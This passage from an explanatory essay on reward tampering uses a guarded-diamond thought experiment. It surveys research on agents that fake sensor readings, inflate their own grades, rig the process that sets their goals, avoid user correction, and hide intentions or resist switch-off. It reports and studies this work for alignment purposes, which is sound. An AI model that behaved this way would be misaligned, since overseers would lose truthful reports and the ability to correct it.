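The owner could also replace the judge with a program that awards the point based on the camera's image. A program doesn't get tired, isn't swayed by flattery, and can score millions of simulated nights using few resources. A human judge may also hold the AI back, because if she rates plans before anyone has tried them, she will mark down a good plan that she doesn't understand.

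### Rewards from signals in the world

In a book chapter, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI agents' rewards should come from the agents' own experience. They expect a new generation of agents to surpass people by learning mainly from that experience. Steven Byrnes quotes their plan for these rewards at length in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) and argues that it would fail.

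Silver and Sutton want to base rewards on what they call grounded signals. They list more than twenty, including profit, error rates, exam results, health metrics and energy consumption. They suggest that even one such signal, pursued very effectively, might produce a broadly capable agent, because a simple goal in a complicated world can require many skills. But an agent with one fixed signal wouldn't do whatever its user wanted, so they propose a neural network that computes a reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks for help with her fitness, the network might combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. If she wants to learn Spanish, it might use her exam results.

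The user also sometimes says how satisfied she is, and this feedback adjusts how the network chooses and combines the signals. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization at two levels, with user feedback at the top and grounded signals below. A little human data could then guide a lot of learning that needs no human. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver applies the idea to the story of an AI that covers the world in paperclips. He says that once the paperclips began to distress people, their feedback would change the combination of signals. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research.

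"Grounded" here means the number comes from events in the world, not from someone's opinion of a plan. The number may still not be what the user cares about. A step count is a reading from a device on her wrist, so a reward based on it is perception-based, like a point for an image of a diamond.

Byrnes works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents and agrees that powerful AI will probably be of this kind. He objects that an agent could raise every signal on the list in ways the user would hate. It could attach her step tracker to a paint shaker, or force her to exercise without end and stop her from switching the agent off. It could bribe or threaten whoever runs the Spanish exam. If her feedback counts towards the reward, the agent can gain by coercing her into giving good feedback.

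He doesn't think the upper level helps. He pictures it as two buttons, "good" and "bad", with which the user adjusts the weights on perhaps 100 signals. If every setting of the weights rewards something dangerous, even a clever method of choosing between them will select a dangerous one.

Byrnes supports this "every" with examples and a challenge to write down a reward function that he can't exploit, but he doesn't prove it. Combining signals does make faking harder. A tracker on a paint shaker records thousands of steps, but the user's heart rate is still that of someone sitting down. Suppose the vault has a scale and a heat probe as well as a camera, and the AI earns a point only if all three indicate a diamond. If the AI needs two nights to falsify each sensor, tampering takes six nights instead of two and becomes worthwhile after 120 nights instead of 40. This protection depends on the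 AI having to falsify each sensor separately. If all the readings pass through one computer that the AI can alter in two nights, tampering again becomes worthwhile after 40 nights.

Byrnes also expects developers to have years of success with such agents, because when an agent misbehaves, they can switch it off, change the reward and train it again. He thinks this will stop working once an agent plans well enough to work around their intervention, for example by hiding its intentions. In a comment on the post, he says his conclusion holds whether the agent thinks about its reward explicitly or just finds ruthless behavior natural. This partly answers Alex Turner's point that training needn't produce an agent that aims at reward, but it still assumes that training on these signals would make the agent ruthless one way or the other.

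On April 25, 2025, Byrnes added links to Sutton's reply on X and to his own answer, but his post doesn't describe the content of either. Silver's podcast remarks are the fullest defense of the plan that Byrnes discusses. They depend on people being able to express their distress and on the system still responding to it, and Byrnes thinks a capable agent could interfere with both.

In the comments below the post, one reader argues that an AI that waits for people to grade its work loses most of its value and can't safely go beyond what an expert could check. Byrnes replies that people can grade results instead of methods. For example, an investor could tell an AI to earn a billion dollars, and she could wait to press a reward button until the money has been in the bank for a while. She wouldn't need to understand the business plan. Byrnes expects this to work until the AI can seize the button.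 He doesn't expect it to work for alignment research, where people have often accepted wrong arguments and the result may not show who was right.

### False readings and false beliefs

When a program scores the camera's image, people sometimes describe tampering as the AI deceiving itself, which conflates two situations that need different remedies.

Suppose thieves tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens without the AI's knowledge and take the diamond. The AI is deceived, because its world model gives a probability close to 1 to the diamond still being there. Now suppose the AI itself tapes up the photograph and leaves the doors open. Its world model may correctly give a probability close to 0 to the diamond being there and a probability of 1 to earning the point. In that case, the AI has no false belief about the vault, and it produces the false image because the program scores images.

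More information helps only if the AI has itself been deceived. If it is trying to keep the diamond safe and the owner tells it about the photograph, it has a reason to take the photograph down. An AI that put up the photograph to earn reward already knows about it, and a better world model would only help it fake the image more efficiently. Extra sensors and tests for faulty equipment can therefore help an AI that has been deceived. They also make faking harder for an AI that knowingly fakes its readings, but the owner has to change what earns the reward to remove the incentive.

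An AI could also move from one situation to the other. If it keeps training its world model on images from the covered camera, its prediction that the diamond will appear in them will be right every night, even if the diamond has been stolen. If it also keeps no record of having covered the lens, it might eventually believe the images.

In Ring and Orseau's thought experiment, the agents that use a delusion box choose it knowingly, for its effect on their observations. An agent in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), an early software demonstration, also alters its observations knowingly. The demonstration consists of programs that approximate the theoretical agent AIXI and run in a web browser. The agent explores a small maze in search of a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets the agent rewrite its sensors so that every later percept carries a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest whole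 number that the programming language handles reliably.

The agent plans six steps ahead. It looks for the dispenser normally until the second tile comes within six steps, and then it goes straight there. After that, every action brings the maximum reward, and the agent stops doing anything useful. Aslanides offers this as an illustration and reports neither the number of runs nor a comparison without the tile. The large payoff made the outcome almost certain, but the demonstration shows how a short planning horizon can keep an agent on its task until the opportunity comes within that horizon.

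Aslanides also describes a failure that requires no tampering. Two of his agents seek percepts that they consider improbable. When he put a source of random percepts next to their starting position, they stopped exploring and watched it. A third agent, which seeks percepts that change its beliefs about the maze, ignored the noise and explored as usual because the noise carried no information about the maze.

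### A model that grades itself

Developers of language models increasingly use a model's assessment of its own work during training. This makes the shortest possible channel, because the model writes the number that becomes its reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first work out when an agent should prefer such a channel to its task. Suppose that one action always yields the maximum reward of 1, that it is always available, and that honest work yields at most $r < 1$ on average. With a discount factor $\gamma$, taking the manipulating action forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Working honestly once and then doing whatever is best is worth at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

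$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r,$$

which is positive for every discount factor. In the vault, where $r = 0.95$, the AI would gain 0.05 points a night. Covering the lens pays off only after 40 nights because it takes two nights to arrange. Writing down a high grade takes no time, so it pays off from the first night.

Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions.

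- In the control condition, an external score of the answer was the reward, and the model gave itself no grade.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer, but the external score alone determined the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from tying reward to the grade rather than from grading itself. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

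On summaries, Llama's reward under self-grading rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't, so tying reward to the grade accounts for roughly 0.37. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When the grade didn't affect reward, the models barely inflated their grades on reviews and arithmetic, or graded themselves too low. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

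Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst for summaries because it is less clear what counts as a good one. The scoring method probably contributed, because it measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score well below 1, and a model that gave it a high grade would count as inflating the grade. This makes the figure of 0.55 weaker evidence of overconfidence. The comparison between conditions is less affected because they used the same scale.

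The experiment can't show whether the models believed their grades. Training made high grades more likely because they earned reward, and this could happen with or without an internal estimate of how good the summary was. The models also didn't have to find a weakness in the system, since the researchers had given them control of the score. Africa and Ting conclude that separating grades from reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate them in models of this size. They warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, but they didn't test this.

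### A button that satisfies the agent

A designer might hope to make such a channel harmless by limiting how much it can pay. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with agents in small grid worlds. In one of them, DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, Metoyer's agents earned an internal reward for satisfying three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need $h_k$ starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The total drive $D$ is the sum of the squared needs, and the internal reward at each step is the fall in $D$. Over $T$ steps, everything except the first and last values cancels:

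$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0 = 3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75.$$

So no policy can collect more than 0.75 in internal reward per episode. In some runs, Metoyer turned an otherwise useless action into a button that set all three needs to zero. He trained the agents with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and counted a run as successful if the agent reached the goal in at least 90% of its late episodes. Across four DoorKey settings, 71 of 80 runs succeeded without the button and 2 of 80 succeeded with it, using the same random seeds. In a second grid world, all 20 runs succeeded without the button and none of the 20 succeeded with it.

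Unlike an AI that tampers for more points, these agents earned less than they would have by reaching the goal. An episode that doesn't reach the goal can return at most 0.75, and the trained agents got about 0.7. On each of 200 layouts that Metoyer checked afterwards, pressing the button once or twice and then reaching the goal returned at least 1.46. An owner who had correctly worked out that abandoning the task earns less would still have been wrong to expect the agent to learn to complete it.

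In the slower-growth settings, the agents ended up pressing the button on 6% to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random, so it isn't quite accurate to say they learned to press it. Their choices were still close to random after two million steps of training. Metoyer suggests that a nearly random agent presses the button often enough to collect most of the 0.75, and that these frequent small rewards may then make it hard to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal. He didn't test this explanation.

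The satisfaction signal was useful until the agents could produce it themselves, and penalizing each press made it useful again. All these runs used the same DoorKey seeds and learning settings.

| Reward used in training | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Goal only | 11 |
| Goal and needs, no button | 20 |
| Goal and needs, free button | 1 |
| Goal and needs, 0.01 per press | 3 |
| Goal and needs, 0.1 per press | 20 |
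| Goal and needs, 1 per press | 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of the 20 runs would succeed at a penalty of 0.1. He reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed, which makes the successful predictions easier to trust. The penalty works because the designer can count every press. The vault's owner could penalize known movements of the robot arm in the same way, but not a method of tampering that she hasn't thought of.

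A follow-up paper, Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), tests whether an automatic search would find a reward that resists the button. Metoyer used two search methods to try 240 combinations of needs and growth rates over 1,560 training runs, in worlds without a button. The reward Metoyer selected from one of the searches was good by ordinary standards. In a world not used in the search, agents using it averaged a success rate of 0.457 over the course of training, compared with 0.004 for agents with only the task reward.

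Metoyer then retrained agents with this reward on DoorKey, with and without a free button. Average success over training was 0.829 without the button and 0.136 with it. All 20 runs succeeded without the button, but only 4 of 20 did with it. Agents with only the task reward had averaged 0.286, though on different seeds. He had publicly predicted a collapse before collecting these data. A search can select against a weakness only if it appears in the worlds used for testing.

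### From grid worlds to large models

In a small grid world, researchers can read the latent state directly, run the same world with and without a way to tamper, and compute the best possible behavior for comparison. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, such as that a capped reward is safe from exploitation. These experiments also show that a score can fail to reflect how well an AI does its task even when the AI has no wish to cheat and no false belief.

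These experiments can't show how often large models tamper. Metoyer gave his agents a button as one of seven actions, so they soon found it by acting at random, whereas an AI in a real system might have to find a software flaw that nobody has pointed out. His agents also began with no knowledge and acted almost randomly, which is central to his explanation of why they failed. A large language model has already been trained extensively on human text and can do many tasks before anyone rewards it, so it might never get stuck this way. But it might also infer from a description what a button does, as the agent in the maze could predict the tile's effect, and then press it deliberately. Metoyer mentions a possible parallel in the training of language models but says his data have no direct bearing on it.

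The study by Africa and Ting is closer to current practice because it uses language models, but these have 7 or 8 billion parameters and could cheat simply by writing a high number. Larger models might not cheat, or might cheat less visibly. Experiments in which larger models attack an automated scorer are better evidence of what they will do when tampering takes some ingenuity.

### Human and machine perceivers compared

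The owner can now compare a person who judges the image with a program that scores it. In all three columns of the table, a photograph covers the lens and the diamond is gone.

| | A person judges the image | A program scores the image and the AI is deceived | A program scores the image and the AI knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who falsely believes that the diamond is there? | the judge, and perhaps the AI | the AI | nobody, unless the owner trusts the score |
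| Who can notice the error? | the judge, if something makes her suspicious | the AI, if other evidence conflicts with the image | the AI already has |
| Who has a reason to correct it? | the judge | the AI, if it wants the diamond kept safe | the owner, once she finds out |

A scoring program has no beliefs about diamonds, so removing the judge also removes the only one who might wonder why the picture looks exactly the same every night. The owner can add an alarm for repeated images, but somebody has to think of that test beforehand. Even when the AI knows about the photograph, the reward gives it no reason to share that information.

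Which channel is easier to alter depends on what the AI can do. If the person and the program receive the same image, covering the lens takes two nights either way. But a program that accepts the photograph once will accept it every night, and an AI that has a copy of the program can test thousands of fakes without anyone knowing. Unlike the program, a person can become suspicious. She may look twice, and she remembers a failed attempt. Like an inspection, her suspicion can make tampering not worth the risk even if she has only a small chance of finding the photograph.

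An AI without an arm may find the person easier to influence, because it can send her an explanation of a suspicious image but can't talk to a program that compares pixels. If the program's input is a file the AI can edit, the program is again the easier target. A grade the AI gives itself is the easiest to inflate, because the AI doesn't have to alter anything to raise it.

Silver and Sutton's two levels use both the AI's perception and the human's, and how much the human level adds depends on the goal. The user with the fitness program can feel that she is no fitter, whatever her tracker shows, so her feedback draws on evidence from outside the device. If she is learning Spanish, she can test herself by trying to hold a conversation. The vault's owner can't sense her diamond independently, so if she rates the AI from the same camera image that the program scores, a photograph of the diamond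 placed in front of the camera can earn a high reward at both levels.

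## Rewards defined on the inferred state of the world

An AI that has put a photograph over the camera lens still knows that the pedestal is empty. The owner could use this knowledge by rewarding the AI for what its world model implies about the diamond rather than for the camera image. The camera would still provide evidence to the model, but a false image would not itself be rewarded.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard (2012) proposes defining rewards on the inferred state of the world. He starts from how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from his mental model of them. Events he sees in a film don't change his beliefs about the real world, because he knows they are make-believe.

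### Why the agent declines the delusion box

Hibbard's agent has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to how well things are going. It plays the part of the reward, but the agent computes it itself, in two steps. The agent first looks for the model $q^*$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations, where the prior $\rho(q)$ favors simple models:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

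It then considers each course of events $z$ that could have happened behind the observations, and averages their utilities according to how probable the model makes them:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q^*)\; u_{q^*}(h, z).$$

In the vault, let the utility of a night be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't. The average is then the probability that the diamond is there. On a night with a clear lens and a working camera, this is 1 or 0, as before. After the AI has covered the lens, its history contains the arm's movement to the camera as well as the image of a diamond, so the model attributes the image to the photograph. Hibbard points out that the utility has to depend on actions, because an agent that considered only its observations couldn't allow for having blocked its own view.

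The choice of scoring model also matters. If each night's points come from the model the AI has that night, the AI could gain points by covering the lens, erasing its records and eventually coming to believe the false images. In Hibbard's examples this brings no gain, because the agent predicts a plan's results with the model it has when it chooses the plan. The table compares the expected scores over 100 nights, using the same numbers as before.

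| Plan | The image decides | The AI's later model decides | The AI's present model decides | Nights with the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, lens clear | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Cover the lens, leave the doors open | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, and erase the records | 98 | about 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the lens, keep guarding | 98 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The last row shows a limit of the proposal, which removes the AI's reason to cover the lens but doesn't automatically give it a reason to keep the lens clear. That reason has to come from the usefulness of the images.

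In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable that the agent can observe directly keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts the next value, and it can overwrite its own observations, which amounts to having Ring and Orseau's delusion box. If it leaves its observations alone, it predicts three steps in four with certainty and guesses the other, for an average of 0.875 points per step. If it keeps the box switched on, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. The agent therefore leaves the box off. Likewise, the vault's AI would keep the lens clear if the images helped it to shut a door on approaching thieves. But in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need observations.

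Hibbard also proves that such an agent won't rewrite its utility function into one that the box could satisfy, because the change would be no improvement under its current utility function. The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement and that nothing in its environment can read or alter its program. He supports his main claim, that the agent won't delude itself, with two worked examples, which he says are not a general proof.

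### Tracing the incentives

Everitt and colleagues looked for conditions under which the idea works more generally. They use the distinction from the first section between tampering with the program that computes the reward and tampering with that program's input. To find out when an agent has a reason to do either, they draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate symbols mark the agent's decisions, its rewards and everything else.

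An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can cause that thing and the thing in turn raises its reward. The agent can therefore have such a goal only for things that lie on a path of arrows from its actions to its reward. With a reward computed from the image, the vault has three such paths:

- action → diamond → image → point
- action → camera → image → point
- action → scoring program → point

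The owner wants the AI to use only the path through the diamond. The path through the camera allows tampering with the input, and the path through the scoring program allows tampering with the reward function. If a path is missing from the diagram, the AI has no incentive of that kind, but the presence of a path shows only that the AI may have one.

To keep an agent from raising its score by changing its scoring program, designers can have it evaluate every future state with its current program, an idea Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. A change to tomorrow's program then adds nothing to the score of today's plan. But the agent will act tomorrow on whatever program it has then, and its behavior depends on whether it takes this into account.

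They illustrate this with a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, she corrects the program to reward diamonds, and the agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that evaluates outcomes with its current program and takes later changes into account when planning avoids the user, because after a correction it would stop collecting rocks. An agent that evaluates outcomes with its current program but plans as though the program would never change has no reason to avoid her, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

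An owner who expects to correct her own mistakes should prefer an agent that ignores future changes to the program. If she worries more about accidental damage to the program, she may prefer an agent that protects it. Both results assume that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if, for example, other people can inspect the program, because the agent may then alter the program to persuade them that the agent will cooperate.

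Belief-based rewards, Everitt and colleagues' version of Hibbard's proposal, address the path through the camera. The scoring program reads the agent's belief state instead of the image. Beliefs have to respond to evidence, so the diagram still has an arrow from the image to the belief and doesn't by itself rule out tampering with the camera. An accurate model protects the owner by discounting any image it identifies as false.

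A reward defined on the inferred state depends on how the model encodes its beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence that the diamond is there as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring program that reads the first number as the probability that the diamond is there would then reward an empty pedestal. An agent may try to keep its model from changing if it plans for such changes, but it has no reason to interfere if it ignores them.

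Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards can solve input tampering if the scoring program interprets the beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may gain by entering belief states that the program misinterprets. For example, if the vault's program checked only for activity in the part of the network that represents diamonds, the AI might earn reward by imagining a diamond.

They also consider a program that reads the complete record of actions and observations. Such a program could give no points once the arm had gone to the camera. In principle, the record is always enough if some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the program can give points only to an agent that has followed that policy. But a designer who knew the policy could install it directly. The belief state is a convenient summary of the record and adds no information to it.

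### A model learned from the same sensors

The AI learns its world model from a camera that a photograph or a glass copy can fool, so mistakes in the model also affect a reward based on the inferred state. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), accepts that errors in the model cause errors in the utility function, and adds that the model's errors can also cause serious failures less subtle than wireheading.

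In the earlier calculation, thieves leave a perfect glass copy on 1 night in 100. On that night the AI assigns a probability of 95/96 to the diamond being there, so it earns nearly a full point even though the diamond is gone. Unlike the photograph, the copy is not a trick the AI can use on purpose, because if the AI put the copy there itself, its model would predict a missing diamond and the plan would score 0.

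Planning can still make honest errors more harmful. An AI that compares thousands of plans picks the one its model rates highest, and that plan may rank first because the model overrates it. Suppose the model gives an unusual arrangement of the locks a 99% chance of keeping the diamond safe when the true figure is 60%. The AI will prefer it to ordinary guarding, which the model rates at 95%. If thieves leave the pedestal empty, the camera will show this on about 40 nights in 100 and the model will improve, but if they leave good copies, the images won't correct the model.

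The way the AI learns its model creates a further difficulty. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on a task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. An AI that has only ever seen the pedestal through a clear lens can predict every image with a single variable for "diamond in view", without separate variables for the diamond and its image. Rewarding the AI according to that variable would be the same as rewarding it for the image.

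The best reply is that an agent that can act on its sensors has reason to separate the state of the world from its observations. Hibbard's agent can overwrite its observation for a step or two, and when it stops, the earlier value returns. The agent couldn't explain this with a model that contained only the observation, so it has to add a separate variable that holds the value in the meantime. In the vault, the AI could pass its arm in front of the lens, then move it away and see the diamond again. To predict this, it needs to represent something that stays on the pedestal while the image changes. Everitt and colleagues argue similarly that an agent that can clear the fake diamonds from its view has reason to keep track of the real ones.

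This gives the model an object behind the image, but a glass copy would also stay on the pedestal while the arm went by. The AI needs better evidence to tell the two apart, and the reward can encourage it to look for some. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the program can give a reward only when it is clear that the agent has done the task. Suppose it gives 1 point when the model's probability that the stone is real is at least 0.99, and nothing otherwise. With only an image of a diamond, that probability is 95/96, or about 0.9896, just below the threshold. An AI with a heat probe would therefore use it, and would get the point on the 95 nights when the stone is real. An AI without a probe would never get the point, so the rule would give it no reason to guard the diamond.

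### Learning the goal while pursuing it

So far the owner has written the utility function herself. For a goal more complicated than a diamond on a pedestal, she might prefer an AI that learns what she values as it works. But such an AI would have evidence about its goal as well as about the vault, and it may gain by influencing that evidence.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives an example from chess. An agent treats its reward as evidence about a true utility function that it doesn't know. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1, and a neutral result is worth 0 either way. It can set its sensor to report a reward of 1. If it loses and the sensor reports 1, it will conclude that losing is worth 1. It therefore expects more value from losing with a rigged sensor (1) than from a neutral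 result (0), so it rigs the sensor and loses on purpose.

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to actions for which two predictions agree. One is how likely the agent is to receive each possible reward, and the other is how likely the true utility function is to assign that reward. With the rigged sensor the agent is certain to receive a 1, but it gives only a 1/3 chance to the true function's assigning a 1, so the action is off limits. With an honest sensor, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral result. In general, the restricted agent maximizes

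$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} P(s \mid a)\,P(u)\,u(s),$$

where $s$ is the state that action $a$ leads to and $u$ ranges over the possible utility functions. The observed reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it.

This doesn't require designers to list the ways of tampering or to recognize them inside the agent's model. Designers do have to make the two predictions agree whenever the sensors work, and Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating them in a few situations where tampering is impossible. Their theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter also warn that some utility functions may directly assign high utility to self-delusion. The state of the world includes the condition of the sensors, so a goal about that state can be a goal about the sensors.

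Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a goal and pursue it over the same period. They call the learning process uninfluenceable if it consists of finding out facts about the environment, and those facts settle the goal whatever the agent does. With $\mu$ for a possible environment and $R$ for a possible reward function, the condition is

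$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's history $h$ can change its belief about which environment it is in, but not which goal belongs to each environment. A process is riggable if the agent can shift the goal it expects to end up with through its choice of policy.

In their main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. A child who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, while a child who wants to be a doctor gets only 1 for becoming one. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask.

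Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of this, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still walked over to ask her, because only hearing the answer would set its goal. It earned 9.5, when going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money with its goal still undecided. Its expected reward was 4.9 under that undecided goal, but −0.1 under the goal it could predict they would have given it.

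An agent can manipulate the process that sets its goal even if the average outcome of that process is fixed. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent will make the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

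Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened otherwise. If an agent is told to maximize the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. If it is told to maximize the reward that the person would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. On the grid, they gave an agent the goal that the mother would have stated if it had gone straight to her. When the agent was certain of her answer, it went directly for the money or the stethoscope, whichever she would have named. When it wasn't, it asked her first or, if the parents were sure to agree, asked the father, who was nearer.

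Suppose the vault's owner wants the diamond guarded but her nephew wants the vault empty, which the AI can arrange every night. If the AI adopts the wishes of whoever it asks, it will ask the nephew, because it earns 100 points by emptying the vault for him and 95 by guarding the diamond for her. If its goal is instead whatever the owner wrote in a letter before the AI was switched on, the nephew's answer is at most evidence about what the letter says.

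This protection makes the goal harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the owner has to decide a lot in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may disregard a real correction if the user would not have made it in the imagined case. The agent still has reason to seek information about its goal, perhaps by interrogating the user. The designers also have to define "the owner" and "wrote" in terms that apply to the AI's model.

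### Which variable is the diamond

Even if the model is accurate and the goal is settled, someone still has to specify which part of the model represents the diamond. Hibbard's agent spends an initial period only learning about its environment. It then switches to a utility function that its designers have written as a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and searches its model for something that fits. The description can include text, pictures, sounds or tables of numbers. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps searching.

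Hibbard assumes that suitable matching methods exist and doesn't describe them. In his first example, the agent has to find the one variable it can't observe. The vault's owner has a harder task, because pictures of diamonds fit a variable for the image at least as well as one for the diamond itself. This is the old problem of saying what an internal state is about. If the model is a neural network, she may not be able to read its variables at all, which Everitt and Hutter count as a main drawback of having designers specify a utility function by hand.

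John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that the difficulty begins with the owner's concepts. People value trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are variables they infer in their models of the world. They want these things to be real, not just to believe in them. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to such a variable, and to say what "corresponds" means. Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to it. For example, a person may care about the happiness of ghosts, but an AI that wants to help her can't make them happy because ghosts don't exist.

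An AI that adopts its owner's model of the world will also adopt the model's errors and predict badly. If it uses a better model, the things she cares about may not appear in it. Wentworth argues that asking her to rank the AI's possible actions doesn't solve the problem, because she can't foresee all their effects and some of the effects may not fit into her model. Genetic engineering, for example, might have made no sense to a premodern thinker. Her choices are also an incomplete guide to what she values, since she may care about strangers whose lives she will never affect.

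Wentworth does think some concepts pick out real patterns. Examining one tree tells you something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice what they have in common. Diamonds are a favorable case because their hardness, density and heat conduction occur together. The owner also doesn't need the AI to share her exact concept of a diamond. She can trust a gemologist who thinks in terms of refractive indices to recognize a diamond better than she can, as long as she has reason to believe his verdicts track what she cares about. This helps less with a goal like "keep my family happy", for which there is no comparable expert.

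A correct match may not last, because a capable AI keeps improving its model. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that understands temperature as the movement of atoms and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. If the agent adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are no longer basic objects, its goal may have no definite meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. An agent whose goal concerns only its sensor readings avoids such crises because the possible readings stay the same. De Blanc rejects that solution because the agent might manipulate the readings.

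He proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one. If $\varphi(s \mid s')$ is the probability with which the new state $s'$ translates into the old state $s$, the new utility is

$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \varphi(s \mid s')\,U_{\text{old}}(s).$$

A computer searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent's old model has four positions, and its new one has five. In the best of ten searches, the new right end translated into the old one, so the agent kept its goal. The new middle position translated into each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the agent would have given the new middle position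 about half the full value.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. A translation can't supply a distinction that the old model lacked. Suppose the vault's AI starts with a single category for diamonds and later learns to tell mined stones from laboratory-grown ones. If both translate into the old category, both keep its full value, and the AI has no reason to stop thieves who leave a laboratory-grown stone in place of the owner's. The owner would have to notice the new distinction and tell the AI which kind of stone she meant.

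## Rewards tied to facts that can be checked

A reward based on the AI's world model works only if the model is accurate and the owner reads it correctly. The owner could avoid relying on either condition by rewarding only claims that come with evidence she can check. A claim is verifiable in this sense if a known procedure can accept or reject it using a certificate, meaning whatever the AI submits to support it. For example, 83 × 97 is a certificate for the claim that 8,051 is not a prime number. Finding these factors takes some searching, but the owner can check them with one multiplication.

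| Claim | Certificate | Check | What acceptance leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,051 is not prime | 83 and 97 | multiply them | nothing, if the multiplication is right |
| A theorem holds | a proof in a formal language | a program checks every step | whether the formal statement says what its author meant |
| A program sorts lists | the program | run it on test lists | what it does with other lists |
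| The diamond is in the vault | an instrument reading | compare it with the range for diamond | whether the reading came from the stone, and whether the stone is still there |

A factorization or a formal proof contains everything needed to check the claim. If the AI submits the same proof in two different worlds, the proof is valid in both or in neither, so there is no latent state for the checker to get wrong. A program's text also determines what it does, but tests run it on only some of the inputs it will receive. An instrument reading, however, comes through a sensor channel like any other observation.

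### Training on verified answers

Developers of language models already use such checks as rewards, in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of what happens when the checks are wrong. They trace the method's name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1, and say that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

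In a typical version, the model makes several attempts at a problem and the verifier gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

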